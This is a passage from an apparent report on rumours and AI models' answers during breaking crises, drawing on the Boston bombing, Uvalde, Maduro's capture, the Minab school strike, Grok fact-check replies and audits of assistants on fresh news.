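An earlier study of the 2010 earthquake in Chile found about one correction for every false tweet, which raised hopes that users would correct false rumours themselves. Corrections also appeared in Boston, but usually later and in far smaller numbers.

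The rumour about the girl began with a true report. At about 6:30 p.m., NBC News reported that the bombs had killed an eight-year-old spectator. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user wrote that the child was a girl who had been running in the race. Within minutes, another user added a photograph of a young runner and presented her as the victim. The first user may have been filling gaps in the news, as the sense-making account predicts, but Starbird and colleagues describe the second as deliberately spreading a falsehood. An assistant that checked only whether an eight-year-old had died would have found NBC's report and confirmed the rumour.

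Tripathi had been missing for a month when the FBI released blurred pictures of two suspects, and some users thought he resembled one of them. Before 3 a.m. on 19 April, tweets falsely claimed that the Boston police had named him, which made the rumour seem official. The number of tweets accusing him jumped from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690, and some traditional news outlets repeated the accusation. The FBI and news outlets named the real suspects just before 6:40 a.m., and the rumour died down within a few hours. Tripathi had nothing to do with the attack and had died weeks before it.

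For nearly four hours, an assistant that was asked about the accusation would have found thousands of posts citing the police but no statement from the police themselves. It should have said that it couldn't find a police statement, and declined to link a named person to the bombing based on a resemblance.

Official statements had much less effect on the rumour that the government had carried out the attack. It returned even after the authorities had identified the suspects and arrested the surviving one. People who believe that the government carried out an attack have little reason to accept its account of who did. The corrections may also not have reached them, since Starbird and colleagues found that the people posting corrections seemed to be having a separate conversation from those spreading the rumour.

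The ratios describe three prominent falsehoods that the researchers chose after seeing them spread, so they can't be applied to the average rumour. The data also had gaps, because Twitter limited collection at busy times and collection sometimes failed completely. Twitter, now X, has since begun attaching Community Notes, which are corrections written by users, to some posts. A note helps only people who see the post after the note appears.

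### News organisations as sources of rumour

News organisations spread rumours in the events that Zubiaga and colleagues studied, even though they cited their sources more often than ordinary users did. An assistant that relies on them might therefore avoid many of these problems but still repeat rumours. Accounts with many followers relative to the number they followed tended to support rumours whether or not they proved true, and to sound certain. Most of the accounts with the highest ratios belonged to news organisations. The researchers suggest that competition to publish can make verification a lower priority.

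News organisations can also stop rumours. An executive summary in the Columbia Journalism Review argues that doing some verification before passing on a claim often takes minutes rather than hours. DataEthics' *How Legacy Media Help Spread Rumors* describes University of Washington research in which "official" accounts, including the media's, both spread and corrected rumours, and a denial could slow a rumour down. *Caution*, a case study of five rumours from the 2017 G20 summit, found that a rumour was most likely to stop if official sources debunked it early and forcefully. All five had been debunked, however, so the study can't show what happens to rumours that officials ignore.

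An assistant should therefore trace a news report to its origin before counting it as confirmation. In preliminary work, Starbird and colleagues noticed that false tweets from Boston contained more links than corrections did, but the corrections drew on a wider range of sources. Maddock, Starbird and colleagues (2015) followed up on four Boston rumours in *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* and included the variety of linked websites among their measures of how a rumour behaves.

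### Accurate stories that mislead

The Boston rumours contained false statements that people could correct. A story with no false statements is harder to deal with and can reach many more people. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured the effect of such stories about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook. They compared links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links, many from mainstream news outlets, that still cast doubt on the vaccines.

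The researchers reasoned that a post changes behaviour on a large scale only if it is persuasive and many people see it. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they first showed 130 headlines to thousands of people in randomised experiments and measured how each one affected their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. They then used ratings from a separate group and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and weighted each link's predicted effect by its number of views.

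The figures in CIDRAP's *Study*, a summary from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, are enough to approximate the last step. Flagged links received 8.7 million views among roughly 233 million American users, or about 0.037 views per user. In the experiments, false claims lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.06 points per user, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.05. They estimated a loss of 2.28 points for the unflagged sceptical links, 46 times their estimate for the flagged ones.

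The *Chicago Tribune* reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine and that the CDC, the US public health agency, was investigating. The headline received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Even if each view had only half the effect of a view of a false claim, the headline would have had about three times the total effect of the flagged links. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media probably never click on it.

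The headline was partly true because the doctor had died, but it implied that the vaccine was the cause. Answering only "yes" when asked whether the headline is true would repeat that harmful implication. An assistant should confirm the death, then add that a death after a vaccination is not evidence that the vaccine caused it, and that the investigation had not established a cause.

The 46-fold difference is an estimate that rests on several assumptions. The experiments measured intentions to get vaccinated, not vaccinations, and survey participants may read headlines more attentively than people scrolling through Facebook. Simple multiplication also assumes that the tenth alarming story is as persuasive as the first. Flagging may have kept the false posts from spreading, so their small total effect doesn't show that fact-checking them was useless. The study also covered three months of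 a vaccination campaign, which moves much more slowly than the first day of a disaster. Still, false posts were more persuasive per view, and the unflagged stories had a larger total effect because many more people saw them.

### What guidance tells officials to say

Public health agencies have had to decide what to say before the facts are settled, and their advice resembles a good answer about the chemical plant. The CDC's *CERC* (2018), a manual on crisis and emergency risk communication, tells officials to be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, show respect and promote action. Being right can include saying what is known, what is not known, and what is being done to fill the gaps. In the first phase of an emergency, officials should explain simply who is at risk and what people can do about it. The manual's sample questions from the public include whether they need to treat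 their drinking water.

The CDC's checklist *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication* warns against reassuring people too much, and argues that panic is rarer than officials imagine and comes from mixed messages rather than bad news. It advises officials to answer "what if" questions when people need to prepare for the possibility, because otherwise somebody with less at stake will answer them. It also advises them to offer a minimum, a maximum and a recommended middle response. For the resident near the plant, the minimum might be storing a few bottles of water, the maximum using bottled water for everything, and the recommended response using it for drinking and cooking.

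Similarly, the World Health Organization's *Communicating risk in public health emergencies* strongly recommends that authorities state their uncertainties and indicate what is known and not known at a given time, though it rates the evidence for this as moderate. Its reviewers found that openness about uncertainty was generally associated with good outcomes, including trust, but sometimes with bad ones. They also found that both the public and experts often misunderstand statements about likelihood, which is another reason for an assistant to avoid giving the resident a figure such as 3.1%.

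The advice to be first suits officials better than assistants. A water company can be first because it has its own test results, but an assistant with no information of its own could be first only by guessing. Even for officials, speaking early can conflict with keeping the message consistent, because early statements are more likely to need changing later. The CDC lists late information among the main pitfalls of crisis communication, while WHO's reviewers associate trust with avoiding rapid changes in what the public hears.

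### When the official account was wrong

In May 2022, a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. Governor Greg Abbott at first praised the courage of the officers who responded. As PBS's *Cascading failures and no urgency during Uvalde shooting* recounts, state lawmakers and journalists later established that officers had gone in and out of the school for more than 70 minutes without entering the classroom where the shooting was taking place. The US Justice Department called the initial narrative inaccurate and found that 77 minutes passed after the first officers arrived before officers confronted and killed the gunman.

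Steve McCraw, the director of the Texas Department of Public Safety, also wrongly accused a member of the school's staff of propping open a door. According to PBS, the Justice Department found that inaccurate and conflicting statements from the authorities had led to rumours and misinformation in the following days.

A post on the first day saying that the police had held back would have been correct, even though it contradicted the governor. An assistant that treated his praise of the police as confirmation would have called the post false. It should have attributed the praise to him and added that no independent investigator had yet established what the officers did. The claim about the door needed the same caution because it would have made someone else responsible while the police response was in question.

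One well-known failure can't show how often early official statements are wrong. In Boston, the FBI's announcement was correct and ended a false accusation. But the FBI was identifying suspects, while the authorities in Texas were describing their own side's conduct.

In *Associate Attorney General Vanita Gupta Delivers Remarks*, Gupta concluded that officials should give the public timely, accurate information and openly correct mistakes. Correcting mistakes is harder for an assistant, because it usually can't reach someone who has closed the conversation. If its first answer gives the time and names the official behind each statement, the user can at least tell later which parts a new announcement has overturned.

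## What assistants told people in the crises of 2025 and 2026

Unlike the first official account in Uvalde, the US government's startling announcement about Venezuela in January 2026 was correct, but two popular assistants told people that the events it described had not happened.

### The capture that ChatGPT denied

On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours after the raid, the technology magazine Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed any confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, answered that the premise "is not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". The AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted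 with breaking news* that Wired's executive editor consulted him about the two failures, and that Claude and Google's assistant had not made the same mistake.

The Tow Center, describing the test in CJR, calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it mentions late 2025. That seems generous, since the answer also states that no invasion had captured Maduro. "I don't know" would have been better than either reply, because someone who had read a correct news report could have come away believing the report was a hoax.

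Wired described the errors as "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff, which it said was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. But Claude and Google's assistant also run on models with cutoffs, so a cutoff alone can't explain why only two of the assistants failed. The Tow Center's explanation, that those two failed to search when they should have, fits better. It notes that OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT can choose when to search, and that Perplexity promises content from the web in real time. The Tow Center considers it a product defect when an assistant sold this way doesn't search on a plain question about current events.

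Marcus explains ChatGPT's recovery differently. When he tried it a couple of hours later, it no longer made the mistake, and he supposed that OpenAI's staff had patched this particular problem. If so, the correct answer that the Tow Center got on 5 January is little evidence of what makes ChatGPT search. However, another test from the same day suggests that any patch was incomplete. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) describes asking four assistants whether Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed that he had. ChatGPT cited news articles but treated the reports as speculative. When the journalist then asked whether the capture was legal, ChatGPT called the event fictitious and said that Trump was not the sitting president.

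That last error fits Wired's earlier cutoff date for ChatGPT better than Republic World's date of August 2025, when Trump had already been in office for seven months. Either way, ChatGPT seems to have used the web for one question and old training data for another in the same session. Inconsistent decisions about when to search would produce this pattern, but a few questions from three sets of journalists can't establish how ChatGPT makes those decisions.

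Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this means that something about the wording or context led the system to use less computing power on the answer, which could then rely on outdated data. Nobody outside the company knows what triggered the flag. If the question's startling content played a part, the system would tend to use less computing power when current data matters most, because an accurate question about an extraordinary event can look very much like a scam.

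The capture also produced partly true claims. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* examines viral pictures of Maduro under armed guard at an airfield. The US administration had confirmed the capture but released no official image of him in custody, and a watermark detector showed that Google's AI tools had produced some of the pictures. Someone who pasted one into an assistant and asked "Is this real?" needed to hear that the picture was fake but Maduro had been captured. An assistant that denied the capture would also have rejected the picture, but it would have misled the user about the event.

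### The school in Minab

The Maduro question had a definite answer within hours. A strike on a school in Iran eight weeks later raised several questions, and their answers became known at different times.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of a US and Israeli campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. Three sets of images then circulated, and assistants made mistakes about at least two of them.

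Videos from Minab showed crowds in front of a destroyed building. A viral post claimed that one of the videos came from a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. DW's *Fact check* (2026), published on 4 March, established that the footage was authentic and looked nothing like the video from Peshawar. DW also found that Grok, xAI's assistant on X, had wrongly linked the footage to Peshawar.

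A British member of parliament shared another image, which appeared to show parents leaning over their children's body bags. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, concluded that it was fake. A forensics expert pointed out that several shrouds carried an identical portrait and that some people in the background had impossible limbs. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact could find said it had shared the AI-generated picture "symbolically". So this was a fake image of a real event, and many of the people who shared it were probably upset about the event itself.

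One photograph showed long rows of freshly dug graves. It was authentic, and researchers confirmed the location from satellite imagery. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, which draws on a Guardian article, records that Gemini and Grok misidentified the photograph as showing an unrelated disaster in Turkey or Indonesia.

EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes the same two-way confusion across the war, with fakes passing as real and people flagging real images as false. A developer can't fix this by making an assistant more suspicious of dramatic pictures, because that would improve its answers about the body bags but worsen its answers about the graves. The assistants also named another country as the location of the graves, which was more harmful than expressing doubt because it gave the impression that they had traced the picture to its source. If they could not establish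 where the picture was taken, they should not have named a place.

Grok had made a similar error in August 2025, when it said that an Associated Press photograph of a girl pleading for food in Gaza was taken in Iraq in 2014. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) found that people who dismissed the photograph were relying on Grok's answers, which shows that an assistant's mistake can become evidence for a new false claim.

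### How many died, and who fired

The death tolls for Minab also differed. DW cited a UN report of around 150 dead and an Iranian state media figure of at least 165, but could confirm neither. Full Fact gave the Iranian authorities' figure as 168. The Times of Israel's *US probe said to indicate American forces likely launched strike* reported that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva spoke of 150 students, and that only Iranian authorities had provided a count. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) later put the toll at at least 175.

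Some of these figures are compatible. For example, 150 students and 15 other people could have died, and early counts often rise. But all the figures may come from the Iranian authorities, so an assistant should give the range and its source instead of choosing the figure that appears most often.

The dispute over responsibility lasted longer. Iran blamed the United States and Israel. Israel reportedly denied responsibility the day after the strike, and Al-Monitor (2026) notes that Trump at first blamed Iran. Other people claimed a misfired Iranian missile had hit the school, often with unrelated pictures as proof. On 6 March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither the United States nor Israel had accepted responsibility. It cited experts who said the tight pattern of damage in satellite pictures was consistent with a targeted airstrike, and it reported that the strikes had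 also hit a neighbouring compound associated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

Later evidence pointed to the United States. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found American forces responsible for a Tomahawk missile strike on the school, as Human Rights Watch (2026) recounts. Al-Monitor said US forces might have used outdated targeting data that did not distinguish the school from the neighbouring military base. Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cited an unnamed US official and added that the formal investigation would probably take months.

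A preliminary finding from unnamed officials is normally fairly weak evidence, but this one deserved more weight than the earlier denials because the investigators had no obvious motive to blame their own side. An assistant that deferred to the American president would have led its users to blame the wrong country.

### A part-by-part answer about Minab

Suppose that a user asks about Minab on 4 March, and that Full Fact has already published its check. The user pastes in an invented post that shows the fake picture of the body bags with the caption "An American missile killed 168 schoolgirls." A part-by-part answer, which splits a claim into its parts and gives the standing of each, could say this:

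> The claim is only partly true. A strike did hit a girls' primary school in Minab on 28 February, and verified videos show the destruction. But this picture is AI-generated and doesn't show the victims. Many children died, though the exact number is uncertain. Iranian authorities give a total of 168, which may include adults, and a UN report gives around 150. I can't find an independent count. As of 4 March, nobody has established who fired. Iran blames the US and Israel, Israel has reportedly denied it, and the US military says it is investigating. Satellite images show several strikes around the school, which fits an air attack better than a single misfired Iranian missile.

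The last sentence shows the user which way the evidence leans without giving a verdict that nobody could yet support. Answering only "false" would have meant denying the children's deaths along with the picture, and answering "true" would have meant endorsing the picture and treating the American role as settled.

Eight days later, the assistant can still say that the strike was real and the picture is fake. Only the part about responsibility needs to change much. The assistant could now say that, according to unnamed officials, a preliminary US military finding holds American forces responsible, and that the full investigation is not finished.

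### One fake video, 312 replies

Journalists usually write about an assistant's answer because it is wrong, so the Maduro and Minab cases show that such failures happen but not how often. To find the rate, researchers need a large sample of answers that weren't chosen for being wrong. They can collect one from Grok because it replies publicly when a user tags it under a post on X.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* covers an earlier conflict between the two countries, in June 2025. Grok published about 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June, and the researchers used GPT-4.1 to identify nearly 130,000 about the conflict. The largest subject, at almost half of those posts, was misinformation and verification, such as old footage, fake videos and unconfirmed claims.

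One AI-generated video, which seemed to show a ruined airport in Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views. The person who posted it insisted it was real and invited people to ask Grok. Grok contradicted him, but other users kept asking, and it replied 312 times in all. Before a correction appeared under the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. About 3% more treated the damage as real but placed it at a different airport.

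Grok's verdict sometimes changed within a single minute, so new information can't explain all the differences. If each reply independently had a 31% chance of confirming the video, two friends who asked separately would have had a 43% chance of getting conflicting answers (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). Each would have seen one confident reply and had no reason to suspect that someone else might get the opposite answer.

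The wrong replies often contained some truth. Some attributed the damage to a real Houthi missile attack on the airport on 4 May. In a similar case, Grok accepted a fake video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv because CBS News, Newsweek and CNN were reporting real strikes. Retrieval found accurate news but made the answer worse. A real strike makes real footage more likely, but it also gives people a reason to fake footage, so reports of a strike are weak evidence that a particular video is genuine. Grok also invented evidence, claiming to read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the picture when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

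Grok did better with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab looked at more than 170 of Grok's replies, and all of them said it could not verify the claim. Abstaining was safer than guessing, but a search might have turned up the more useful fact that the same author had already published the same post as an April Fool's joke.

### What changed when a correction appeared

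The correction under the airport video was a Community Note. The earliest screenshot of it is from 2:39 p.m. Grok started citing the note a minute later and went on to use it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. DFRLab reports that accuracy improved, although a few replies still accepted the video as real. Comparing replies before and after a note can't normally prove that the note made the difference, because other corrections may appear at the same time, but in this case Grok cited the note itself.

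Grok's answers therefore depended on what it could find, and it usually had to answer before a post had a note. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025. About 18% of the requests asked Grok to verify something. The median verification request came six hours after the post, and Grok's median reply to requests of all kinds took less than three minutes. When a post got a note that other users rated helpful enough to display, the note took a median of 21 hours to appear. For 86% of these posts, somebody had asked Grok before then.

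Most posts had no note. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) took a 10% sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". Excluding deleted posts and replies within conversations left 29,294 posts. Only 968 of them (3.3%) displayed a note by the time of the analysis, and only 55 of those had a visible note before the first user asked. The airport video therefore shows what Grok can do in an unusually favourable situation.

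Notes can also be wrong. The Columbia Journalism Review describes one that led people to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulating its coverage of a protest. The BBC and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that the video was from the protest after all. An assistant that repeated the note would have made the same accusation.

Another limitation is that X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Wack and Warren's sample included 2,981 notes confirming posts, and X displayed none of them. In the Minab case, a note could therefore appear under the posts that falsely called the genuine footage old, but not under the footage itself to tell readers, or Grok, that it was authentic.

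### Grok's use of professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers can fill part of that gap. Factnameh, which checks claims about Iran in Persian, verified footage from the Minab school within hours of the strike. Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February 2026, 147 times on the day of the strike and 214 times the day after, according to *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, published by ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total was 560 mentions across 17 languages.

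Nearly two-thirds of those mentions came in the first two days of the war. This suggests that a fact-check can reach people through an assistant almost immediately, when they most want one, and in languages the fact-checkers don't publish in. Some of the replies repeated Factnameh's findings about the school. But DW found Grok attributing Minab footage to Peshawar in the same week, so a correct source on the web did not guarantee that Grok would use it. Full Fact also found that some chatbots still gave wrong answers after it published a correction.

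ASL19 collected only replies that named Factnameh, so its count doesn't show how many other replies ignored a relevant fact-check or whether the collected replies were accurate. The total is also small. ASL19 counted 560 mentions of Factnameh in forty days of the larger 2026 war, while Grok published about 130,000 posts on the June 2025 conflict in four days.

Some fact-checkers also make their work hard for assistants to find. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. An organisation may have good reasons to keep AI companies from copying its articles, but during a crisis, blocking these programs leaves assistants with fewer fact-checks relative to rumours.

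### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

The largest record of these requests comes from Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, whose working paper has gone through several versions. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, they found that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message people sent to Grok in its first six months on X. The researchers' figures have changed as they revised the paper:

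| | Version 2 | Version 5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| English requests to Grok and Perplexity for a fact-check, February to September 2025 | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that professional fact-checkers also rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The figures for version 2 come from the abstract of *@Grok Is This True?*, and those for version 5 from Wack and Warren's summary. The number of requests is well over a million in every version, and Indicator's article gives a further estimate of almost 1.4 million. The comparison with fact-checkers changed more between versions. In version 2, Grok agreed with fact-checkers significantly less often than they agreed with each other, but in version 5 the difference is only 1.4 percentage points. With 188 posts, chance could move Grok's result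 up or down by as much as about seven points. The newest figures are the better guide because they are based on more posts, but they apply to Grok 3, which xAI has since replaced.

Version 5 is weak evidence that Grok 3 was about as good as a professional, because the fact-checkers themselves agreed on fewer than six posts in ten, which makes their ratings an uncertain standard. Agreement rates also count all disagreements equally, however serious the mistake. Two professionals who disagree may be choosing between "half true" and "mostly false", as Lim found for PolitiFact and the Fact Checker, while an assistant that disagrees with both of them may have confirmed a fake video of an airport.

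Version 2 also compared Grok and Perplexity on posts that both had rated. They agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true while the other called it false. At least one of them must have been wrong in most of those cases. Republicans were more likely to ask Grok and Democrats to ask Perplexity, so when the two assistants disagree, supporters of each party may get different accounts of the same event. The researchers' survey experiment suggests that such answers change what people believe.

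The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had only 44 views, so an answer from Grok mostly informs the person who asked. A wrong answer in a thread reaches far fewer people than the airport video, which reached millions, but hundreds of people asked about that video and each got a separate answer.

### Doubted posts are often true

People often ask about posts that Grok judges true, so an assistant would be wrong to treat a user's doubt as a sign that a post is false. Wack and Warren had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify Grok's answers, and found 24,439 posts with at least one answer. Grok judged 40.0% of them true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to give a verdict on 2.1%. Among posts on war and geopolitics that got a plain verdict, Grok judged 50.8% true.

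These figures reflect Grok's verdicts, which nobody checked against the facts post by post. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of 600 posts. Among those it could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This makes it unlikely that Grok was answering at random, but both assistants could have made the same errors, for instance by relying on the same inaccurate news report. Claude classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question. Leaving them out raised the overall share of posts judged true, among those with a plain verdict, only from 51.4% to 53.2%.

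The exact share is uncertain but probably well above zero. An assistant that dismissed every doubted post during the sample's two months, which include the capture of Maduro and the day of the Minab strike, would have been wrong about many. ChatGPT's answer about Maduro is one example of this error. Professional fact-checks could encourage assistants to dismiss doubted posts, because fact-checkers concentrate on falsehoods. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts in a collection from 39 organisations were "true". An assistant that looks for a fact-check of a suspicious post will therefore find far more debunkings than confirmations.

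The 20% of verdicts that were mixed, covering roughly 4,900 posts, are the closest available estimate of how often people ask about partly true claims, but the estimate is rough. Claude was told to count a reply as "true" if Grok confirmed the claim with minor caveats, so the "true" group includes some partly true claims. The mixed group also includes some claims on which Grok didn't take a position. Human coders disagreed with each other mainly over which replies were mixed. When Perplexity judged the central claim in a sample of the mixed posts, it found 100 of the 167 it could resolve to be accurate, which suggests that many of these posts contained some truth.

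Community Notes give limited evidence about partly true claims that Grok judged true. X displayed a note calling the post misleading on about 150 (1.6%) of the posts that Grok had judged true. In 37% of those notes, the contributor did not dispute the central claim but objected to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail. Grok and the contributor may both have been right in these cases, because Grok assessed whether the claim was accurate and the contributor assessed what readers would conclude from it.

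Grok declined to give a verdict on 2.1% of posts, which also looks low. Nearly a third of the rumour threads that Zubiaga and colleagues studied were never resolved, and many more were unresolved in the first hours, when most people ask. The two samples are not comparable, since people ask Grok about sports and business as well as disasters, and some abstentions are probably in the mixed group. Still, a user who gets a firm verdict within a minute should want to know its basis, and only 30% of the answers linked to a source or named one. Another 60% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 10% gave no evidence, so most users had no easy way to verify the answer.

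## Audits of assistants on fresh news

Grok's public replies show what people ask, but for most of the posts nobody has established the right answer. Auditors avoid this problem by asking working assistants prepared questions with known answers. Several groups did this with recent news in 2025 and 2026, and their results are hard to reconcile. The best model in one audit answered 96% of the questions correctly, while another audit found fault with 90% of the answers about elections.

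### Same-day questions from the BBC

The February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues most closely resembles a user asking about today's news. Each day they used Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 multiple-choice questions for each of six BBC services, based on the service's latest articles and written in its language. Each question was about one detail that could be checked against an article, such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation, and the wrong options were close to the correct answer.

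| Model | All six services | US and Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

These are high scores for events that were only hours old. In a similar test that began in 2022, the best systems with search scored about 60%. But the conditions were favourable, because search was switched on and every question opened with the date, a cue that the answer requires recent information. Someone who pastes in a post and asks whether it is true gives no such cue, so this test would probably have missed a failure like ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture.

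The answer options also raised the models' scores. On 6 April the researchers asked the models one day's questions with and without the options. The models got 86.9% right with the options and 70% to 71% without. Removing the options lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by about 11 points, Grok 4's by 13, GPT-5's by 15 and GPT-4o mini's by 22. The three AI models that marked the free answers counted replies such as "I could not find this" as wrong, so some of the lost points may be abstentions, which do less harm than a wrong figure.

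When the researchers switched search off, Grok 4's accuracy fell the most. Its average number of errors on the 25 daily questions about the US and Canada rose from 0.8 to 12.2, a loss of 46 percentage points, while GPT-5 lost 31. Grok's good score depends on what it finds, so failing to search when it should would lower its accuracy more than its competitors'.

Every model did worst in Hindi. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that the models got about 16% of the Hindi questions wrong, compared with 5% to 8% in the other languages. These figures exclude GPT-4o mini, which is older and smaller than the rest. The models write fluent Hindi, so poor comprehension is an unlikely cause. They often failed to find the Hindi article and answered from an English page on the same subject. For Hindi questions, they cited English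 Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

Some of the gap comes from the test itself. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education news, which the models handled badly in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the search results. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but didn't close it. If the chemical plant were in a Hindi-speaking district, the assistant might miss the local report and answer a resident's Hindi question from an English summary written for readers far away.

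### Answers that were nearly right

Most of the errors came from failed searches or from pages with the wrong details. Some of the examples Suzgun and colleagues publish come from disasters and show how reasonable a wrong answer can look.

In early 2026, floods threatened the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir. BBC Arabic reported that the authorities had to evacuate around 180,000 people, about 70% of the population. GPT-5 found articles that gave 50,000, probably from an earlier stage of the evacuation, and reported that number. Because 50,000 was not among the multiple-choice options, it then chose 10,000. Without the options, a user would have seen 50,000 stated confidently and supported by two news articles, with no way of knowing that it was less than a third of the later figure.

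Gemini 3 Pro made a different mistake about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It was asked when a town councillor learned that his wife, who was in the school, was safe. Gemini found that the lockdown had begun at 13:20 and had lasted "more than two hours" for staff and students, and inferred that he heard at about 15:30. The inference was sensible but wrong, as the BBC's article gave a time after 17:00. Overriding or filling in the evidence in this way caused 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models. During a crisis, readers can mistake such a guess for reported fact unless the assistant says that it is guessing.

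The researchers found no significant relationship between how often a model cited sources and how accurate it was, among only six models. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and came third.

If finding the right page is the main difficulty, better evidence should help a great deal. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models judged claims far better when researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's checks. However, such summaries largely give away the answer, and they don't yet exist six hours after an explosion.

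### One false detail

People who ask about a crisis often have a detail wrong. Suzgun and colleagues gave four models questions that had each been altered to include one such mistake. The models scored 19% to 70% on these questions, compared with 88% to 96% on ordinary questions about the US and Canada from the same four days.

One of the altered questions stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. His father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, had died, but the son is alive. The options included "Jesse Louis Burns", the father's birth name, and "Jesse Louis Jackson", the name the father took after his stepfather adopted him. The researchers scored the last option, "None of the above", as correct because the question rested on a false premise.

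GPT-5 replied, "The birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. is Jesse Louis Jackson Jr.," cited Wikipedia, and chose "Jesse Louis Jackson". The sentence is true, but someone who asked the question would go on believing that the son was dead, much as the driver in Grice's garage example, told that there is one nearby, assumes that it is open.

A model that detects the mix-up can still be marked wrong on the test, because it may interpret the question as being about the father and choose "Jesse Louis Burns". In a conversation, that would be the most helpful reply, as long as the model added that the son is alive.

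A model can also score the point without noticing the false premise. Another question, about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, asked who the six survivors were. The five descriptions offered as answers each add up to nine people, because the original article described the nine dead. A model that searched for the survivors and found no match could choose "Insufficient information to answer" without realising that the question had confused the survivors with the dead.

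The researchers therefore recorded separately whether each model flagged or corrected the false detail in its reasoning:

| Model | Noticed the false detail | Chose the option scored as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

In at least 32 of its 100 questions, Claude noticed the false detail but still chose an option scored as wrong. Grok chose the correct option at least 11 times without noticing it. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Claude couldn't find the right fact or picked the wrong letter, and that Grok's search often turned up the correct facts anyway. The scoring could also explain some of the difference, since it penalises a model for answering the question the user meant to ask.

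The first column matters more for partly true claims because, as the researchers point out, a model that flags the false detail warns the user even if it then gets the answer wrong. By that measure, Claude did much better than its 46% suggests, and Grok did worse than its 70% suggests. GPT-5 did badly on both measures.

### Claims that fact-checkers were still checking

Full Fact asked about claims that were already circulating instead of using artificially altered questions. Starting in February 2026, shortly before publishing a fact-check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They asked again after publication. In the first five months they found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

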